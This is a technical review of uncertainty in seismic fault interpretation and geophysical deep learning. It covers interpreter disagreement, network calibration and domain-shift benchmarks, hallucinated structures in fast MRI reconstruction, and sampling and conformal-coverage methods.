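Interpreters who agree on the explanation can still put a fault in very different places. In *Impact of seismic image quality on fault interpretation uncertainty* (2017), Alcalde, Bond and colleagues asked 196 people, from students to specialists with over 30 years' experience, to trace one large fault on a seismic image from the Gulf of Suez. Seventy worked on a version whose vertical axis showed the waves' travel time, and the other 126 on a version converted to depth. The conversion stretched the image and cut its contrast to about a third of the original.

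Both groups agreed fairly well near the surface. At the base of the image, the middle half of the interpretations covered twice the width on the depth version as on the other. The outermost interpretations were about 15 kilometres apart on both versions of the 31-kilometre section. Both groups worked from the same survey, so the extra spread came from the image quality.

Three-dimensional surveys let interpreters follow a fault from one section to the next, but Schaaf and Bond (2019), in *Quantification of uncertainty in 3-D seismic interpretation*, still found a wide spread. They collected interpretations of the Gullfaks oil field in the northern North Sea from 78 final-year students, who also had data from 14 wells. The standard deviation of the position of the three main faults ranged from 384 to 791 metres, and it grew with depth and noise. Along one fault, it was nearly four times as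 large in a noisy stretch as in one with clear reflections.

The students' maps also implied different throws (the vertical distance a fault has shifted a layer). Where two of the faults meet, the median throw was about 180 metres, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 144 metres. Further along the same fault, the median was about 40 metres, and the middle half spanned 36 metres.

Even the smaller spread could matter to a storage company. If the tight layer above the CO2 is 50 metres thick and a fault shifts it by 20 metres, most of the layer on one side still touches the layer on the other. If the fault shifts it by 60 metres, the two sides no longer touch, and whether CO2 escapes depends on the fault itself. Geologists use this vertical shift, called throw, to predict how well a fault seals, so an error in tracing the layers carries over into the leakage estimate.

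The students connected the faults in 11 different ways. The layout that the geologists Fossen and Hesthammer had published for the field in 1998 corresponds to either the second or the fourth most common of these. How faults connect determines how many separate compartments a reservoir has, and so where injected fluid can go.

Well data narrowed the spread of the students' horizons in the west of the survey, where the reflections were strong, but not in the noisy east. Schaaf and Bond suspect that students short of time concentrated on the better part of the image. This was the students' first course in three-dimensional interpretation, so professionals would probably differ less. The study is therefore a more reliable guide to where interpreters are likely to disagree than to how much they disagree.

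In the noisy stretches, the students tended to continue the shapes they had drawn where the image was clear. Schaaf and Bond see this as geological reasoning that neural networks lack. But it is still a prior, and a smooth continuation can be wrong.

### How sure people are of what they draw

The *CRACKS* project collected fault labels on the F3 survey from people with different amounts of training, whose work can be compared on the same 400 sections. The 26 novices were online workers who had watched a five-minute video about faults. The eight practitioners were graduate students who had worked with seismic data but had not labelled faults. The one expert was a geophysicist. All of them marked each fault as certain or uncertain.

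The researchers then trained networks on each group's labels to find faults, and scored them against the faults the geophysicist had marked. A network got credit for a fault if its box overlapped the geophysicist's box by at least half, and false alarms lowered its score. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of labels | Faults marked | Marked as certain | Network's score for finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|
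| 1 geophysicist | 7,636 | 11% | 0.425 |
| 8 practitioners | 48,064 | 24% | 0.278 |
| 26 novices | 176,029 | 48% | 0.219 |

The scores for practitioners and novices are averages over networks that each learned from one person's labels.

*CRACKS* reports that the geophysicist was certain of 14.5% of the faults they marked, but that figure matches only the training portion of the data (118 of 815). The full counts give 850 of 7,636, or 11%. By either figure, annotators with more training were certain of a smaller share of their faults. The geophysicist also marked more faults than the average novice, about 7,600 against 6,800, but was certain of far fewer.

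The interpreters meant different things by "certain". Nobody knows how many of the faults the novices marked as certain actually exist, so the novices may have been overconfident or the geophysicist too cautious. A company that kept only the faults marked as certain would get a map that depends heavily on who marked them.

The networks trained on novices' labels scored about half as well as the one trained on the geophysicist's, although they learned from ten times as many sections. Combining the labels of all 34 non-experts raised the score to 0.354, still below that of the geophysicist's network. The best results came from training a network on a non-expert's labels first and then on the geophysicist's small set of 815 training faults. These networks reached 0.466 when the first labels came from a practitioner and 0.460 when they came from a novice.

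However, the geophysicist supplied both the training labels and the answers used for scoring. A network trained on those labels could learn the geophysicist's habits, such as where to end a fault or when to split one in two, and score better for it. The project tested consistency by including 40 of the sections three times without telling anyone. The geophysicist's repeated labels agreed with each other better than the other groups' did. That rules out careless labelling, but not mistakes the geophysicist makes consistently.

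A second geophysicist could reasonably give different answers. *CRACKS* notes that people who monitor earthquakes look for active faults, while people who plan CO2 storage care about whether faults seal. The study's geophysicist also worked only from 2D images, without well data or the usual software, to keep the comparison with novices fair. The study used the F3 survey partly because its faults are easier to see than those in some other surveys, so disagreement could be greater elsewhere.

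### Asking several experts

A company that needs more than one expert's opinion can use expert elicitation, a formal way of turning several experts' opinions into probabilities. Usually each expert gives an estimate alone, the group discusses the reasons, and the experts then revise their estimates or agree on a joint one. Macrae and colleagues suggest using it to judge how likely each competing interpretation is, and point to work by Polson and Curtis, whose 2010 paper *Dynamics of uncertainty in geological interpretation* examined how geologists reach such decisions together.

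Experts give private estimates before they confer because discussion can produce agreement without adding evidence. If five geologists separately choose the same explanation, a company has five opinions, but it may have only one if four of them adopted a senior colleague's view. Keeping the first estimates on file lets later readers see whether the experts agreed before the discussion.

Companies can check experts' estimates directly by hiding some boreholes, asking people to interpret the rest, and measuring how far the interpretations differ from the hidden data. This works only where there are many good boreholes, which a new storage site is unlikely to have, so researchers including Bond, Lark and Monaghan have examined elicitation as an alternative.

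The 2007 results also show why voting is a poor way to combine opinions. The most common explanation was compression, chosen by 26% of the 412 participants, so a vote would have picked the wrong answer. Listing everyone's explanations works much better. If a company chose five people at random from that pool and they worked separately, the chance that at least one would recognise the inversion is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%, compared with 21% for a single person. In practice the gain would be smaller, because colleagues who trained together or know the same region tend to share assumptions. The company would still have to find out which explanation was right.

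### What a reviewer can add to a network's output

These experiments are indirect evidence about review, because the participants all started with raw data, whereas a reviewer starts with somebody else's answer. Reviewing could be easier, since spotting a fault that displaces no layers takes less effort than mapping a whole survey. But reviewers could also do worse, because people who have seen one answer may stop looking for others. The studies also didn't compare networks with experts on an image with a known answer, so they can't show which is more accurate.

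The experiments support asking reviewers to explain how a structure formed. When a network marks a fault through the tight layer above a CO2 store, a geologist who glances at the map and approves it adds little, even with decades of experience. A more useful reviewer would write a few sentences on how the fault formed and which layers were there when it moved, then try to do the same for a second explanation. If one of the histories doesn't work, the company can drop that explanation. If both work, it has a reason to buy more data. The trial suggests that the writing takes minutes for a single section. Writing a history for every fault in a large survey would take much longer, so experts would have to concentrate on the places where it could change a decision.

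An expert can therefore show that an interpretation is impossible much more easily than show that it is the only possible one. Each of Macrae's five experts would have had good grounds to approve their own interpretation of the North Sea image, but most would have had to reject a network that reproduced a colleague's. If a developer scored that network against only one of the five, its measured accuracy would depend on which expert the developer chose.

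## Tests of the confidence that image-labelling networks report

An image-labelling network can attach a probability to every point it marks, which most interpreters do not do. If a network gives a probability of 0.9 to a fault through the tight layer above a CO2 store, the storage company would like to know whether such marks are right nine times out of ten. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its marks are right at every level of confidence, so that marks at 80% are right 80% of the time. An accurate network can still be poorly calibrated, because it can find most of the faults but attach the wrong probabilities to them.

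### How a network produces an uncertainty

The simplest source is the raw output. The last step of a fault network turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and a rock-type network produces one number per type, adding up to 1. Researchers often convert these numbers into an uncertainty with the entropy, which for a fault probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. If the training set contained many similar-looking breaks and only half were faults, the output for another such break should be near 0.5. The raw output can therefore reflect ambiguity in the data, but not uncertainty in the network, because it comes from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

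Developers normally use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, only during training. If they leave it on afterwards and run the same image through the network 20 or 30 times, the variation in the outputs indicates how much the answer depends on particular weights.

An ensemble of networks trained from different random starting weights is more direct but more expensive.

Both methods approximate the ideal prediction under Bayes' rule, which would average the predictions of every possible set of weights according to how probable each set is given the training examples. Networks have far too many weights for anyone to calculate this average exactly. SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) keeps training a network after it has settled, with steps large enough that the weights continue to move around the solution. It records their average and spread, fits a bell-shaped distribution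 to them, and draws new sets of weights from it. Dropout and SWAG explore the surroundings of one solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can settle on quite different ones.

All three methods give several outputs for each point, so the total uncertainty can be split into a part from the data and a part from the network. The total is the entropy of the average output. The data part is the average of the individual outputs' entropies, and the network part is the difference. If two networks both output 0.5 for a point, the total is 1 bit, all from the data. If one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, so the total is still 1 bit. But each output is nearly certain, so the data part is only 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 comes from disagreement between the networks.

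None of these methods detects a mistake that every run shares. Lukas Mosser and Ehsan Zabihi Naeini give an example in *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, the 2021 study that compared all three. In their synthetic training images, the displacement on a fault shrinks to zero at its tips, and the labels extend to the tips, past the point where the image shows any break. Every member of an ensemble trained on such labels could learn to draw faults too long. The training set also contained only normal faults, the kind that forms when rock stretches, so agreement between the members would be weak evidence about a thrust fault.

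### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts all the points in a test set into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of points in bin b, and N is the total number of points. For a fault network, confidence is the fault probability, and accuracy is the share of the bin's points that really are faults.

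Suppose one bin holds 1,000 pixels with an average confidence of 0.9, and 700 of them are correct. The gap is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. If the test image has 100,000 pixels, this bin has a weight of 0.01 and adds only 0.002 to the total. If the other 99,000 pixels are background with accurate probabilities, the network's calibration error is 0.002, which looks excellent even though three in ten pixels in the bin are wrong, rather than the one in ten that their confidence implies.

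Faults fill so little of an image that background pixels dominate the calibration error. If 2% of the pixels in a test set are faults, a network that output 0.02 everywhere would have a calibration error of zero without locating any faults. A network is less likely to do well by accident on a calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence bin by bin.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pixels at 0.9 lie in shallow rock, where all are correct, and the other 500 lie in deep rock, where 400 are correct. Overall, 900 are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. A company that wants to store CO2 in the deep rock would be relying on labels that are right 80% of the time but have a reported probability of 90%. Networks that label faults tend to be less accurate at depth, so a developer should check the two zones separately.

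### Fault networks on synthetic and real images

Mosser and Naeini measured calibration on 400 synthetic volumes with known fault locations. They compared five versions of the same network design: one plain network, one trained with extra weight on the rare fault points, an ensemble of three, dropout with 30 runs, and SWAG. They repeated the test after replacing 20% of the samples in each volume with that volume's maximum value, a kind of noise absent from the training data. In the table, overlap means the number of pixels that both the network and the labels mark as faults, divided by the number that either marks.

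| Method | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, noisy | Overlap, clean | Overlap, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Extra weight on faults | 0.030 | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Dropout | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| SWAG | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

On clean images, the plain network was about as well calibrated as the ensemble. The calibration curves were good across the whole range for every method except extra weighting, so the low errors don't come only from the background. The ensemble's clearest advantage was its overlap on noisy images, 0.33 against 0.24 for the plain network. Noise cut the plain network's overlap by more than half but raised its calibration error by only 0.006, which is a reason not to rely on calibration error alone to detect a failing network.

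The network with extra weight on faults overestimated their probability considerably, and the training objective explains why. If the true probability at a point is p and a missed fault costs w times as much as a false alarm, the output that minimises the expected penalty is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

When faults fill 2% of a volume, balancing the two classes requires a weight of w = 49. A point with a true fault probability of 0.1 then gets an output of 4.9 / 5.8, or about 0.84. Developers often use such weights because they help a network start finding faults early in training. In this test, the other networks needed about 25,000 training steps to catch up with the weighted network, but then overtook it. A developer who knows w can reverse the formula, at least if training came close to the ideal, but a geologist who sees 0.84 on a map cannot tell that the true probability is 0.1.

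The researchers also ran the ensemble, dropout and SWAG on three real surveys, where they could judge the results only by eye. The most instructive case is the salt dome in the Dutch F3 survey. The training set contained no salt, so one would expect high network uncertainty there and little data uncertainty. The ensemble and SWAG showed high uncertainty of both kinds, and dropout showed only data uncertainty.

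A company that trusted the dropout map would blame the recordings and might pay for a new survey, when it could have added examples of salt to the training data. The result also gives reason to doubt that the dropout maps Runhai Feng's group made of F3 cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. SWAG produced the sharpest faults on F3, and Mosser and Naeini took this sharpness as a possible sign of overconfidence.

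### Rock types, salt and a single-pass method

Training 30 networks and running them on a new survey takes 30 times as much computation as doing the same with one. In *RADMI*, Stevens, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026) proposed a way to estimate uncertainty from a single run.

A rock-type network first condenses the image into a coarse summary, then rebuilds a full-size map in stages. At each stage it holds a list of numbers for every location. RADMI measures how strongly the lists at one stage depend on those at the next, a quantity called mutual information. The software takes a small square window from both stages, treats the positions inside it as samples, and assumes that the numbers follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. The mutual information is then

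I = ½ log(|Σ_a| |Σ_b| / |Σ|),

where Σ_a and Σ_b describe how the numbers vary together within each stage, Σ describes how they vary across both, and the bars denote determinants. The software slides the window over the whole image, repeats this for each pair of neighbouring stages, and averages the results with more weight on the finer ones. In a uniform layer the value is low. Where two rock types meet, the network has to combine conflicting information and the value rises.

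The researchers tested this on F3, with labels for six rock units, including the Zechstein, which contains the salt. They trained on 360 sections and tested on 200 others. Since nobody knows the true uncertainty, they used the entropy of a 30-network ensemble as a reference. They also compared each method with the places where the network's label was wrong. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of uncertainty and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

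| Method | Runs per image | Agreement with the ensemble | Agreement with actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 30 | 30 | n/a | 0.57 |
| RADMI | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Label changes during training | 300 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Dropout | 20 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of the raw output | 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The ensemble was the best guide to errors, and RADMI came fairly close with a thirtieth as many runs. On ordinary correlation, which also accounts for the size of the values, RADMI's lead over the raw output was smaller (0.54 against 0.49), and the ensemble scored 0.72.

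Raw output looks much worse here than it did in the 2021 test, but the tests measured different things. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right on average, and rank correlation measures whether the doubtful places get the highest values. The network that outputs 0.02 everywhere would pass a calibration test but fail a ranking test. Reviewers who want to know where to look mainly need a good ranking, while a company estimating the chance of a leak needs calibrated probabilities.

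RADMI's value is not a probability, so nobody can read "80% likely to be right" from it, and Stevens and colleagues report no calibration error. They present RADMI as a stand-in for the network's own uncertainty, but they compared it with the ensemble's total entropy, which mixes network and data uncertainty. RADMI also responds mainly to boundaries. If a network gave an entire layer the wrong rock type, the layer's interior could appear uniform and receive a low value, though its edges would probably still stand out.

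The evidence also comes from one survey, F3, and the errors are measured against its labels, which are themselves an interpretation. Tests on synthetic salt, where the answer is known, would help but are hard to set up. Dou and colleagues left salt out of their benchmark because salt bodies vary so much in shape and look so ambiguous in seismic images that training on synthetic data has worked less well for salt than for faults.

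### What happens on a new survey

Companies usually want to run a network on ground that differs from its training data, which is known as domain shift. Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested fault networks under domain shift in *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, running more than 200 combinations of training and testing with eight network designs and three data sets. The data sets were the synthetic volumes of FaultSeg3D, the *CRACKS* geophysicist's labels for F3, and Thebe, a survey off north-west Australia with geophysicists' labels on 1,803 sections.

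They scored networks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that both the network and the labels mark, divided by the sum of the pixels each one marks. It runs from 0 to 1 and is somewhat more generous than the overlap measure used in the 2021 test. These are their scores for one common design, a U-Net:

| Trained on | Tested on synthetic volumes | Tested on F3 | Tested on Thebe |
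|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic volumes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| F3 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Thebe | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The predictions of the network trained on F3 had almost no overlap with the geophysicists' labels on Thebe. A network trained on all three sets did worse on each set than a network trained on that set alone.

The researchers thinned all the labels to a uniform width, which makes these numbers look worse because a small sideways shift then lowers the score a lot. Even the specialists scored low. Part of the mismatch between the datasets may also come from amplitude scaling. The amplitudes in the Thebe images have a standard deviation of 0.124, against 1.149 for F3 and 1.052 for the synthetic volumes, and Quesada and colleagues suggest that better rescaling before training could help.

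The common remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training on some labelled sections from the new survey. On F3, a network first trained on synthetic volumes scored 0.375 after fine-tuning, slightly above the F3 specialist. But its score on synthetic volumes fell from 0.42 to 0.08, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. On Thebe, a network trained on synthetic volumes and then fine-tuned scored 0.16, below the 0.18 from training on Thebe alone.

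Another approach trains a network so that its internal features no longer reveal which survey an image came from. It scored 0.32 on Thebe but only 0.16 on F3. The researchers say it helps when surveys differ a lot and hurts when they are similar. However, they applied it to a smaller network, and the fine-tuning scores they compare it with match those of the larger U-Net, so the difference in network design may account for some of the gap.

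The benchmark measured accuracy, not confidence. The researchers used each network's training data to choose a separate cut-off above which an output counts as a fault. This is a fair way to compare accuracy, but a network can do well even if its probabilities are badly off. The benchmark also doesn't show whether the F3 network gave low probabilities on Thebe, which would have alerted a user, or gave high probabilities to faults in the wrong places. The 2021 test is only mildly reassuring. Network uncertainty rose considerably when the researchers added noise to the synthetic images, but on the F3 salt dome some of the increase was in the wrong kind of uncertainty.

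A calibration result applies only to the network and type of ground tested, so a developer who fine-tunes the network needs to measure its calibration again. Dou and colleagues argue that the only credible measure of how well a method carries over to new surveys is a blind test on several surveys that organisers withhold from all participants.

### Scoring against labels that interpreters dispute

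Testing on a withheld survey still requires labels, and for field data those labels are an interpreter's reading. In the bin of 1,000 pixels at 0.9 confidence, 700 match the labels. If the interpreter missed a real fault that covers another 150 of those pixels, 850 are correct and the gap is 0.05 instead of 0.2, so most of the apparent overconfidence would come from the interpreter's omission.

A test can allow for disagreement by scoring the network against the labels of several interpreters. Suppose seven out of ten interpreters mark a fault at some point and three don't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the network's probability and the label, where 1 means fault and 0 means no fault, and lower is better. A network that outputs 0.7 scores 0.09 against each of the seven and 0.49 against each of the three, for an average of 0.21. A network that outputs 1.0 scores 0 against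 the seven and 1 against the three, for an average of 0.30, which is worse. If the developer first reduces the ten opinions to a majority vote, the order reverses, and the network that outputs 0.7 scores 0.09 while the one that outputs 1.0 scores 0. Training and testing on a majority vote therefore favours networks whose probabilities don't reflect the disagreement.

Position needs similar treatment. Suppose a label is three pixels wide and the network draws the same fault three pixels to one side. The two don't overlap, so the Dice coefficient is 0. On F3 that shift is about 75 metres, far less than the hundreds of metres by which students' fault positions varied in the Gullfaks experiment. Quesada and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance from each marked pixel to the nearest labelled one, and the reverse. For the shifted fault that distance would be two pixels, which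 describes the error much more fairly. But distance measures penalise stray marks more heavily where faults are sparse, and in one example the prediction that looked closer to the labels had the worse distance and the better Dice score.

Methods like these need more than one person's labels for a survey, which is costly. Dou and colleagues cite 2020 work by Guillon and co-workers on metrics that account for ambiguous labels, and say such scoring is still uncommon. They also find that researchers rarely check calibration. Most published uncertainty maps show only which places are more doubtful than others, and nobody has tested what the values mean statistically. The review describes the dropout maps that Feng's group made of F3 as calibrated, but nobody knows where all of F3's faults are, so the maps could only be checked against an interpretation.

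A network that scores perfectly against a panel has correctly predicted the interpreters' opinions, which may be wrong. For example, it would output 0.7 where seven out of ten interpreters see a fault, whether or not the fault exists. In the experiment with 412 participants, only 21% recognised the inversion that was in the model, so a network calibrated to that panel would have given the true explanation a probability of about 0.2.

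### Whether consistency makes networks better interpreters

Dou and colleagues list consistency among the advantages of deep networks. Identical input gives identical output, which removes some of the subjectivity of individual interpreters. This helps when a company compares repeat surveys. If a network always places the top of the CO2 in a store three metres too deep, it still gets the change between two surveys right, whereas two interpreters could report a change that only reflects their different habits.

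A consistent network can also be more accurate than one person even if it is biased. Suppose interpreters place a fault correctly on average but with a typical scatter of 400 metres, and a network always places it 300 metres too far east. The network is closer than a typical interpreter, but averaging the work of four independent interpreters reduces the scatter to 200 metres, whereas running the network four times gives the same 300-metre error. Real interpreters share some habits, so averaging would gain less than this, but the company would still see that they disagreed, which is useful.

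The guarantee covers only identical input, and repeat surveys are never identical. A program that marked no faults anywhere would also satisfy it. Monitoring requires an answer that stays stable when the input changes in ways unrelated to the rock. The guarantee doesn't ensure this, since the plain network lost more than half its overlap in the 2021 noise test, although corrupting a fifth of the samples is severe.

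Fault maps also vary with the network's design. Quesada and colleagues trained three common designs on the same data with the same settings and got clearly different maps. Whatever the training data, one design tended to show faults as stair-steps, another produced thick blobs, and U-Nets produced thin lines that one variant often broke into fragments. A company that changes its software may therefore get a different interpretation, just as it might with a new human interpreter. An ensemble built from a single design wouldn't reveal this variation, because all of its members would share the same tendency.

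A popular network also repeats its mistakes wherever people use it, whereas an interpreter's mistaken habit affects only the surveys that person works on. But people can fix a network's mistake once, as Carpentier's team did when they corrected the labels for the Leeuwarden survey and retrained the network. The network's confidence might not have helped them spot the mistake, because the network had learned the wrong boundaries from its labels and could have assigned them high probabilities.

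## Tests of networks that reconstruct an unseen object from indirect data

Networks that estimate properties from the recordings have to fill in whatever the recordings leave out. Geophysicists can rarely check the result, so some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where radiologists can compare a fast scan with a complete scan of the same patient.

### False anatomy in fast brain scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the spatial frequencies that make up an image, one line at a time, and software computes the image from them. Collecting fewer lines shortens the scan, but many different images then fit the measurements. A network trained on earlier scans produces one of them.

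*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to test networks that reconstruct brain images from incomplete MRI data. The organisers gave the teams 6,405 complete brain scans to develop their networks and kept back 894 for the test. They deleted three-quarters of the lines from some test scans and seven-eighths from others, and asked the teams to reconstruct the images. A third track also kept a quarter of the lines, but its scans came from GE and Philips machines, whereas the training scans all came from Siemens machines.

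Eight groups sent 19 submissions. The organisers first ranked them by structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years' experience then ranked the top three teams in each track on six cases. They judged how well each image showed the disease, using the complete scan as a reference, and didn't know which team had made it.

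Given a quarter of the lines, the best networks did well, and in some cases radiologists could hardly tell the three finalists' images apart. But some images showed anatomy that the patient did not have. One network drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another, given an eighth of the lines, drew a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. A third added a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a prominent vessel. In other cases a network made an abnormality look like a normal structure, which could hide disease in a clinic.

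The radiologists found these errors by eye, with the complete scan available. The affected images still had high similarity scores, because a false vessel covers few pixels and barely changes an average over the whole image. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method that could detect invented structures. Several radiologists said they would accept none of the images made from an eighth of the lines, and several said the same about the images in the track with other manufacturers' scanners.

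The similarity score was still useful for choosing between networks, since the finalist with the highest score also got the best average rank from the radiologists in 16 of 18 cases, but it didn't show whether that network was safe to use. We also can't learn from the competition how often networks invent structures, because the organisers published examples without counting how many there were. Deleting lines from a finished scan is not quite the same as collecting fewer lines, so Muckley and colleagues recommend confirming the results on scans that were actually run faster.

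### What has changed since 2020

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc (2026) separates false structures a network adds from true ones it removes, and proposes a method for assessing both. Kc warns that both errors are hard to see and that people without ground truth may mistake them for real anatomy. The radiologists in 2020 therefore had an easier job than a hospital doctor or a geologist at a CO2 site would.

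Building physics into a network hasn't stopped it from inventing structure. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) tested networks that use the forward model as part of the reconstruction. It searched for changes to the input, too small for a person to notice, that would make a network do this, and usually found them. It concludes that ordinary noise could easily have the same effect. That is plausible, and Gottschling's theorems show that it can happen, but a deliberate search finds the worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often random noise would cause the problem. The paper suggests using the method to make a large set of false images for training a detector.

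*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) still lists protection against invented structure among its priorities for future work, and notes that the risk grows as scanners collect less data. One remedy it suggests is to reconstruct several types of scan of the same patient together, because a false feature is less likely to appear in all of them. A geophysicist could similarly combine a seismic survey with an electrical one.

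Testing by human readers remains uncommon. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviews 263 studies, of which 63 state how much they shortened the scan. Of the 14 that shortened it eightfold or more, 9 report no assessment by a reader, as do 25 of the 32 that shortened it two- to fourfold. The reviewers extracted these details in a quick screening and may have missed some assessments, but the number of studies reporting none is large.

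### A velocity network and a changed survey

The seismic example I can document shows a loss of accuracy; the researchers did not count false layers. In *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding*, Kumar, Tripathi and Behera (2026) trained a network of a common design to turn raw recordings into a map of seismic wave speeds in the rock. Its typical error was 335 metres per second on the training survey layout and rose to about 495 when they removed some of the shots (firings of the sound source) or receivers, because the network had learned the layout along with the geology.

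The brain scans had a similar problem. GE machines discard some redundant measurements before saving the data. The organisers had seen that step alone reduce a network's similarity score by 0.1 to 0.4 when nobody adjusted for it.

Kumar and colleagues had only 600 training examples and don't claim that networks of this type always fail. But even the result of 335 was worse than that of the conventional inversion they used for comparison.

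### Three ways to draw many models

A network that gives one answer has to average the models that fit the data or choose among them. Three families of methods instead draw many models from the posterior and show the whole set.

**Diffusion models.** Developers take example grounds, add random noise in many small steps, and train a network to undo each step. To make a new ground, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a realistic ground appears. So far nothing ties the result to a particular survey. To make that connection, the software adds a check at each step. It estimates what the finished ground will look like, runs the forward model on that estimate, compares the result with the real recordings, and shifts the ground towards a better fit. This is Bayes' rule written in terms of slopes:

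∇ log p(m | d) = ∇ log p(m) + ∇ log p(d | m).

Here ∇ gives the direction in which a probability rises fastest as the ground m changes. The network supplies the first term on the right, the prior, and the forward model supplies the second. Each random start can lead to a different ground that fits the same data.

In the early steps the image of the ground is still mostly noise, so the software runs the forward model on a rough guess. The proportions of different answers in the final set may therefore differ from their true odds. Dou and colleagues see the main obstacle as the computation needed to run many steps over a large three-dimensional volume. They add that the method is fragile when there are very few wells. Flow matching, a newer variant, needs about a tenth as many steps, but they found almost no use of it on subsurface data.

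**Normalising flows.** These are networks that run in both directions. In training, the network learns to turn the grounds that go with a given recording into a simple bell-shaped cloud of numbers, z = f(m; d). To draw a ground, the software picks a point from the cloud and runs the network backwards. It can also calculate how probable each ground is:

p(m | d) = p(z) × |det ∂f/∂m|,

where the last factor measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around that point. Drawing a ground takes one pass, so flows are much faster than diffusion. But a basic flow doesn't check its output against the forward model, and it can only stretch one cloud, not tear it in two. If the real alternatives are quite separate, it leaves a thin bridge of false models between them. A check against the data would remove some of these, but not those that happen to fit.

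**Ensembles conditioned on data.** The members of this kind of ensemble are models of the ground, not networks. The software draws many grounds from the prior, calculates the data that each would produce, and moves each one according to its mismatch with the real data:

m_new = m + K(d − F(m)), with K = C_md (C_dd + R)⁻¹.

F is the forward model, C_md describes how the ground and its data vary together across the ensemble, C_dd describes how the data vary, and R is the noise.

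If the travel times in the two beds vary independently and by the same amount in the prior, and noise is negligible, K gives half of any mismatch to each bed. When the total travel time is 10 milliseconds, a member that starts at (4, 5) predicts 9 milliseconds, so it moves to (4.5, 5.5). A member at (7, 5) predicts 12 and moves to (6, 4). Both now fit the data exactly, but they still divide the total differently between the beds, and the data can't determine which division is right.

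This method adjusts every member with the same linear rule, so it works best when the plausible grounds follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. It can only create structures that some combination of the starting members contains.

### What a set keeps apart

Suppose a sampler returns 100 models of the CO2 layer that is either 10 or 40 metres thick. If the sampler works, about half the models will show each thickness, always with the matching resistivity.

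If there is a single fault, at either A or B, the company can estimate the chance that a fault cuts the tight layer by counting the models in which one does. The count should be all 100.

The advantage disappears if the software averages the set for display, because the average shows the 25-metre layer and the two faint faults again. A small set can also miss an unlikely but important alternative. If an explanation has a 2% probability, the chance that 50 independent samples all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To check for a leak, a company would want several hundred samples, or a direct search for models that fit the data and include a leak.

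### What a coverage test measures

A range of possible answers that is too narrow gives false confidence. To test for this, researchers make up an underground structure, simulate the data it would produce, run their method on those data, and check whether the stated range contains the true value. They repeat this many times, and the method has the right coverage if its 90% ranges contain the true value in 90% of cases.

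Researchers have to draw the simulated ground models from some prior. If nine out of ten layers are 10 metres thick and the rest are 40, a method that always reports "8 to 12 metres" has exactly 90% coverage, although it is wrong about every thick layer. In an area where half the layers are thick, its coverage would be 50%.

A method can also pass a coverage test by ignoring the data, since the middle 90% of the prior contains 90% of the cases drawn from it. Researchers therefore have to report how wide the ranges are as well as how often they contain the truth.

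Most tests also check one point at a time. If a profile had 20 independent layers, each with a correct 90% range, all 20 ranges would contain the true values only 12% of the time. Neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so the real figure is higher, but it can still be well below 90%. A single range also can't show that a layer's value could be 10 or 40 but nothing between.

### Repairing the range on a new survey

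Kumar and colleagues tested coverage for full waveform inversion. Their main method runs a conventional inversion, then uses six networks to correct the result. Each network also estimates its own error at every point, and the method combines these estimates with the disagreement between the networks to get a spread σ.

They used conformal calibration to turn σ into a range, setting its width from errors on known examples. For each calibration example, the software divides the actual error by σ to get a score. With 99 scores, it takes the 90th smallest. If that is 1.8, every 90% range becomes the estimate plus or minus 1.8σ. A new score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it will be no larger than the 90th in 90% of cases. This holds however poor σ is, provided the new ground comes from the same source as the calibration examples.

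On test grounds from the same generator, the 90% ranges contained the true speed almost exactly as often as they should. The researchers then applied the method to Marmousi-2, a standard artificial section 17 kilometres long that was not used in training. The networks still reduced the conventional inversion's error from 354 to 304 metres per second, but their 90% ranges contained the true speed at only 41.5% of points.

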